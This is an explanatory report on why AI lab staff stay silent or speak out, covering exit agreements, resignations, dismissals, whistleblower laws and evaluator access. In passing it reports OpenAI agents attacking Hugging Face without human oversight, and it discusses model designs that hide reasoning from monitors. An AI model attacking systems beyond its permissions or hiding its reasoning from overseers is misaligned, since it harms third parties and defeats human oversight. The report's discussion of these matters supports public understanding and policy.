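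Fear of damaging relationships may keep insiders silent as much as fear of losing money. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for a 2003 study, and the most common reason for silence was fear of a negative label that would damage relationships they valued. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that AI staff had long been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme".

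### How a mission can push both ways

People can feel loyal to groups beyond their employer. Waytz and colleagues suggested that people might report more if they saw reporting as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly proposed that would-be whistleblowers weigh loyalty to a narrow group against loyalty to a wider one. They found that the decision depends on how abstractly people think about the situation, and suggested that organisations could remind employees of the wider groups they belong to.

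At an ordinary company, the narrow group is the firm and the wider one is the public, so an employee can see when their interests conflict. The conflict is harder to see at a lab whose mission is to protect humanity. Employees who believe their lab is humanity's best hope will think hurting the lab hurts everyone. They will care a great deal about danger and may argue fiercely inside the lab, but they will hesitate to criticise it publicly if a less careful rival could benefit. If they stop believing the lab is the best hope, the same concern for humanity becomes a reason to speak publicly.

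Anthropic's history fits this pattern. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that the company had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing staff aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic may have given its staff less cause, and it was much smaller until recently. But when Jacob Coxon resigned with a public rebuke in September 2026, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public".

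### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI discouraged former employees from speaking out. Departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested equity, as The Information reported. The promise had no end date, and Vox, which exposed the practice in May 2024, reported that signatories could not mention that the agreement existed.

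Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He was a researcher who left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. They campaign for whistleblowers, but his refusal is not in dispute.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause, and it was one of the few times he had been embarrassed running the company. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Executives sign many long documents, so he may not have noticed those passages. OpenAI dropped the threat within days and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo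 didn't lose the fortune he had risked, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

The clause could silence former staff even if OpenAI never enforced it. Suppose 100 people leave a lab. Forty are seriously worried, and ten of those would say so publicly if they were free to. If the threat to their shares silences nine of the ten, the public hears from one critic and may think she is an eccentric. The silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

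In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked the labs for four commitments:

1. Never enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risks, or take back equity because of such criticism.
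2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

Five of the signatories still worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave his name, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. The letter's first demand was the easiest to meet, because OpenAI had just given up the practice that prompted it.

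### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a two-page letter, he warned of a "world in peril" from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say which values or actions he meant, and gave no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that he planned to study poetry and become "invisible", so he evidently wasn't leaving for a better job in AI. But his letter contains no claim about Anthropic that anyone could check.

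In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", she wrote, including their medical fears and relationship troubles. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected those rules to weaken, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

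According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she also wrote that OpenAI's principles "may already" be eroding as it tries to keep users engaged. She argued mostly from incentives and did not accuse OpenAI of having broken its advertising rules. But anyone can test her argument by watching whether OpenAI keeps those rules over the next few years.

Two co-founders of xAI also left that week with friendly public farewells, though Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. A friendly goodbye may or may not hide a serious disagreement. Whizy Kim of Tech Brew doubted that loud departures would do more than quiet ones, or that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset" would stop anyone.

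### Jacob Coxon and the two labs

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He worked first at OpenAI, where he helped build GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to safety research, but said the change did not lift his "feeling of impending doom".

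His resignation posts of 8 September, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to win the race themselves. He had worked among believers in this "better us" argument but rejected it, calling entry into the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

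Coxon then told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify it. He had also written that neither company was acting responsibly. These statements are consistent if he thinks racing is itself irresponsible, but people who read only his posts could easily have concluded that he had seen safety lapses.

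He gave up his Anthropic shares, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too, so what he said did not serve his financial interests. The OpenAI shares may have made resigning easier to afford, and after four months at Anthropic he had less to give up than he would have had after four years. He said the financial cost was barely a factor in his decision.

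Coxon at first meant only to leave Anthropic, but later concluded that resigning publicly might be useful. He told Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he decided alone and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. A network of researchers at non-profits spread his posts, and some of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Critics called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that favour the biggest companies. Seeking advice and getting help with publicity are ordinary and far from evidence of a plot, though only Coxon can say in what order things happened.

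Coxon says he is not a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

### Speaking out without leaving

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, began a reply to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of the risk of human extinction. He added that current models were not an extinction threat. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

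Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, so fear alone does not explain who leaves. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests that they disagreed about whether the case for carrying on was good enough to justify staying. Their jobs may also have contributed to the difference. Hubinger can more easily believe that staying helps because his work is meant to make AI safer, whereas Coxon had spent three years making models more capable and one week trying to make them safer.

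Other current staff spoke up that week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. The Free Press Journal reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance of that at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Six employees told the New York Times that some staff were also pressing executives for a pause.

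A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how this can happen quickly. In a group of ten worried researchers, the first might speak whatever the others do, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, the other nine soon follow. But if the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, the first would speak and nobody would join in, although the ten would be almost as worried and as brave as before. The same people could therefore have been silent in August and outspoken in September without changing their minds, though the July breach had also made many of them more afraid.

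Speaking out also became less risky as more senior people joined in. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace on the Saturday. An employee who says AI is dangerous and should go slower may only be agreeing with the boss. Criticising a specific manager's decision takes more courage, and few of the September statements did so. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan came closest, though he softened it by saying the company was trying its best.

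Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that they have a lot of it, because companies fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys and that hiring will become harder. A specific complaint backed by documents got OpenAI to end its exit agreements within days, which supports his argument. The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. Amodei's essay appeared four days later, but he had signed the July statement long before, and the breach had already given every lab reason to reconsider.

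### What can a departure prove?

A resignation is good evidence that one person believed something strongly enough to give up a job over it, but it is little help in estimating how many colleagues agree. Ten public resignations from a lab of 5,000 would be compatible with 500 worried employees or 2,500, depending on how many of them had savings, had somewhere else to work and were willing to speak publicly.

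People who leave also have motives. Some join competitors, as Jan Leike did, and others build careers as critics, which brings them attention and sometimes income. Someone who has just given up a fortune also has a reason to believe that the danger justified it. People who stay have opposite motives, including unvested shares, friendships and the wish to think that their work does good. Samuel Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is a reason not to explain everything by money. Senior staff usually hold the most shares, so they should be the least concerned if equity were the main influence on their beliefs. But his remark is an impression, and Anthropic's early staff may have joined because they were already worried.

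Nobody in these disputes is neutral, so it helps to look at what each person claimed. Kokotajlo's complaint about the exit agreement was specific, and documents confirmed it. Leike's account of his team's shortage of computing power matched what others told Fortune. David Robinson criticized OpenAI's trial-and-error method, which the company openly defends, so that dispute is about whether the method is wise. Sharma's letter and Coxon's warning about the future are useful evidence of what well-placed people fear, but they aren't evidence that a lab broke a rule.

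An anonymous survey could reach the people who neither leave nor speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns, has designed one with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. According to AIWI, it is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking, and which channels they could use. The survey also includes small questions that only someone working inside such a company could answer, to keep out impostors.

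AIWI has promised to publish a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The results will come from employees who chose to answer a whistleblowing organisation's questions, and employees with a grievance may be the most likely to answer.

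## What protects insiders who report a danger?

The insiders behind the 2024 open letter complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while many AI dangers involve nothing illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's general whistleblower law has this gap and also excludes contractors, whom labs often hire to look for faults in their models.

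California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, narrowed the gap by turning some of a lab's promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to think the lab has failed in one of these duties can report it to the authorities, and the lab may not retaliate. But a vague framework gives employees little to report. When Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with plans and goals, it also left its employees with fewer possible violations to report.

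SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers that break no law. They must be "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether that means a few safety specialists or a large share of the staff. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

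This test is hard to meet. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human oversight, but they killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage. To meet it, the two employees who had warned executives about missing monitors would have had to argue that a much worse incident was foreseeable. A model likely to kill hundreds of people in separate accidents might not meet the test.

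### Where a worried employee can go

Suppose an engineer on a California lab's safety team finds that a new training method makes a model's reasoning much harder for people to check. No law forbids the method. She could take her worry to any of six places:

1. **Her manager.** SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the method creates a danger of the kind it covers.
2. **The lab's anonymous channel.** Large developers must have one, send the reporter monthly updates, and give directors a summary every quarter. She needs only good faith to use it, but she needs reasonable cause to be safe from retaliation. If she reports an honest hunch and the lab finds out who she is, she may have no claim.
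3. **A director.** The law protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee, which probably includes the board.
4. **The government.** She can report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Her report is exempt from public records requests, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the lab has broken no law.
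5. **An outside safety researcher.** SB 53 gives her no protection, so she depends on the lab's permission.
6. **A journalist.** SB 53 doesn't protect her here either, and she may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

The engineer can also ask AIWI, the non-profit that supports AI insiders, for advice through an encrypted app or an untraceable web form. Outside researchers probably have the most technical knowledge of the independent people she could tell, but they are among those the law doesn't protect her for telling. Protection for telling an official who can't act may not persuade many people to speak.

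A lab that punishes a whistleblower faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The fine for breaking SB 53's other rules can reach $1 million. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she forfeited millions of dollars in unvested shares, the damages could be large.

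### Protection outside California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the state's general whistleblower law protects people who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. It also covers contractors, so a contractor who tests models in New York may be better protected than one who does the same work in San Francisco.

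Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. It requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the same three requirements in California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes them as an advance on California. The more important new requirement is a yearly independent audit, which begins in 2028. SB 315 creates no private right to sue, according to BillTrack50's summary, but McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that it amends the state's older Whistleblower Act.

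The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. That Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. The directive also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it works through the national laws of EU members, and most lab staff work in the United States or Britain.

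Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In 2026 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to pass protections for AI whistleblowers. Anthropic's staff have had another federal protection since the company went public in November, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report securities fraud. An employee who reported Anthropic because they thought it had misled investors about safety could rely on it.

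### The labs' own rules

A lab can promise its staff more protection than the law requires. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their whistleblowing policies. Four of the leading labs answered, and Meta does not appear among them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Covers safety concerns that break no rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
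| Covers misleading outsiders about AI? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allows anonymous reports? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards |
| Protects reports to outsiders? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to a regulator |

The companies provided these descriptions themselves, and SB 53 has since made some of them out of date. xAI told the institute that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, but SB 53 now requires large developers to accept reports of catastrophic risk as well. Anthropic said it expected to share more about its policy soon.

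OpenAI also promised less than the table suggests. Asked about reports to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, it claimed the fullest protection, but its explanatory note mentions only agencies that enforce laws or regulations. It said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public statements, though not reports to regulators, and that it had no non-disparagement clauses except where both sides had agreed to one. These terms are a clear improvement on the exit agreements it dropped in 2024.

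All four labs said their whistleblowing staff could open an investigation, even into senior people, without asking managers. Nobody outside the companies can check how often that happens. OpenAI had the most public policy of the four, but several former employees accuse it of retaliation.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that the company was doing too little to protect its models and methods from spies, particularly Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

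OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a report that he and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, were fired for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers six months earlier. He also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that July that the company appreciated his concerns but that raising them "did not lead to his separation".

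Even if he broke a rule by sharing the document, he might have kept his job if he had never written the memo. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof suits this kind of dispute, but it came too late for him. He had reported weak security, not a crime, so California law at the time probably did not protect him. Even now he would have to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk, for example by arguing that a thief could use a stolen model to make a biological weapon.

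### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July staff statement popularized. All three wanted labs to preserve monitorability, the ability to catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning.

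Their dismissal followed a leak. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but the company set out to find its source. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator on METR's team, as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete themselves.

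The researchers deny leaking anything. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, said the article had damaged their effort to get labs to agree on limits to designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to discuss that effort with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put the reasons in writing. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, also denies being the source.

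OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal almost a year earlier. The messages then arrived mixed with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

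OpenAI says it found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It said that it did not discuss individual employment matters and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The company said that using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the firings.

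The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish its findings about former staff, but without those findings the former staff can't answer a specific charge. The three belonged to the same campaign, which is consistent with retaliation. They had also all come under suspicion in the same leak inquiry, which would explain why OpenAI dismissed them together. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

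OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. Retaliation would look more likely if any of them had similar chats with outsiders about something other than safety and kept their jobs. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

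If the researchers sued under SB 53, they would have to base their case on what they told people inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees, and Korbak had warned colleagues for months that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. He believes he lost his job because of those warnings. His messages to Greenblatt would not help him, because the law does not protect reports to outside researchers.

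### When is a warning a leak?

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), found that staff had repeatedly warned executives and the board that too many people could see internal documents and code. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a conference room for executives. Aschenbrenner had made much the same complaint about security in his memo three years earlier. If a lab let every worried employee decide what to tell outsiders, it would be easy to spy on, because spies could pose as worried employees.

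One fact can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. If a new design hides a model's reasoning, outsiders need to know that to judge the danger, but rivals would also like to know that the design works. Suppose a competitor has ten untested designs and can test one a month. Learning which one succeeded elsewhere could save it up to nine months. A researcher's warning can therefore give rivals something valuable even if it leaves out every technical detail.

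Anthropic set the same limit. When it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026, it told its employees to share information with them, except about "model architectures", which it said were especially likely to leak. A model's architecture may determine whether anyone can monitor it. An evaluator who can't ask about the architecture has to infer the danger from the model's behaviour.

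Competition makes this conflict worse because secrets matter more when rivals are close. A detail that saves a competitor three months matters little to a lab that is three years ahead, but it could erase the lead of a lab that is three months ahead. As rivals get closer, labs have a reason to classify more information as secret, and conversations that were once ordinary safety work become breaches. Korbak and his colleagues say this happened to them. They wrote that OpenAI was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that they followed the rules in place at the time.

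They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Written rules would help honest staff and make it harder for a company to invent a breach after the fact, but a lab could write rules that forbid every useful conversation. Under SB 53, a lab may cut trade secrets from its published safety documents, but it has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. A similar record of what a lab forbids its staff to tell evaluators would let a regulator judge later whether the secrecy was reasonable.

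### Bringing the listener inside

If evaluators already work inside a lab, an employee can raise a concern without leaking anything. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not told senior managers. It also cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Because reviewers can leak information too, Homewood and colleagues suggest logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

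Two months after Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than an employee's, as thezvi shows in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the subject a worried employee is most likely to want to discuss. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a cut because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what it can conclude.

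The rules on conversations matter most to would-be whistleblowers. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The team therefore can't hear an employee in confidence unless OpenAI has already approved them. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The programme is new and voluntary, so these terms may improve. For now, Wang's fear that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" seems justified.

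Illinois's auditors could offer a way round this problem from 2028, because a lab won't be able to withdraw the invitation. The law already sets rules on their competence and conflicts of interest. If it also protected any employee who spoke to them in confidence, the engineer with the worrying training method could describe it in full to someone with a duty to keep it secret. She would not need her lab's permission or have to decide for herself which details were safe to share.
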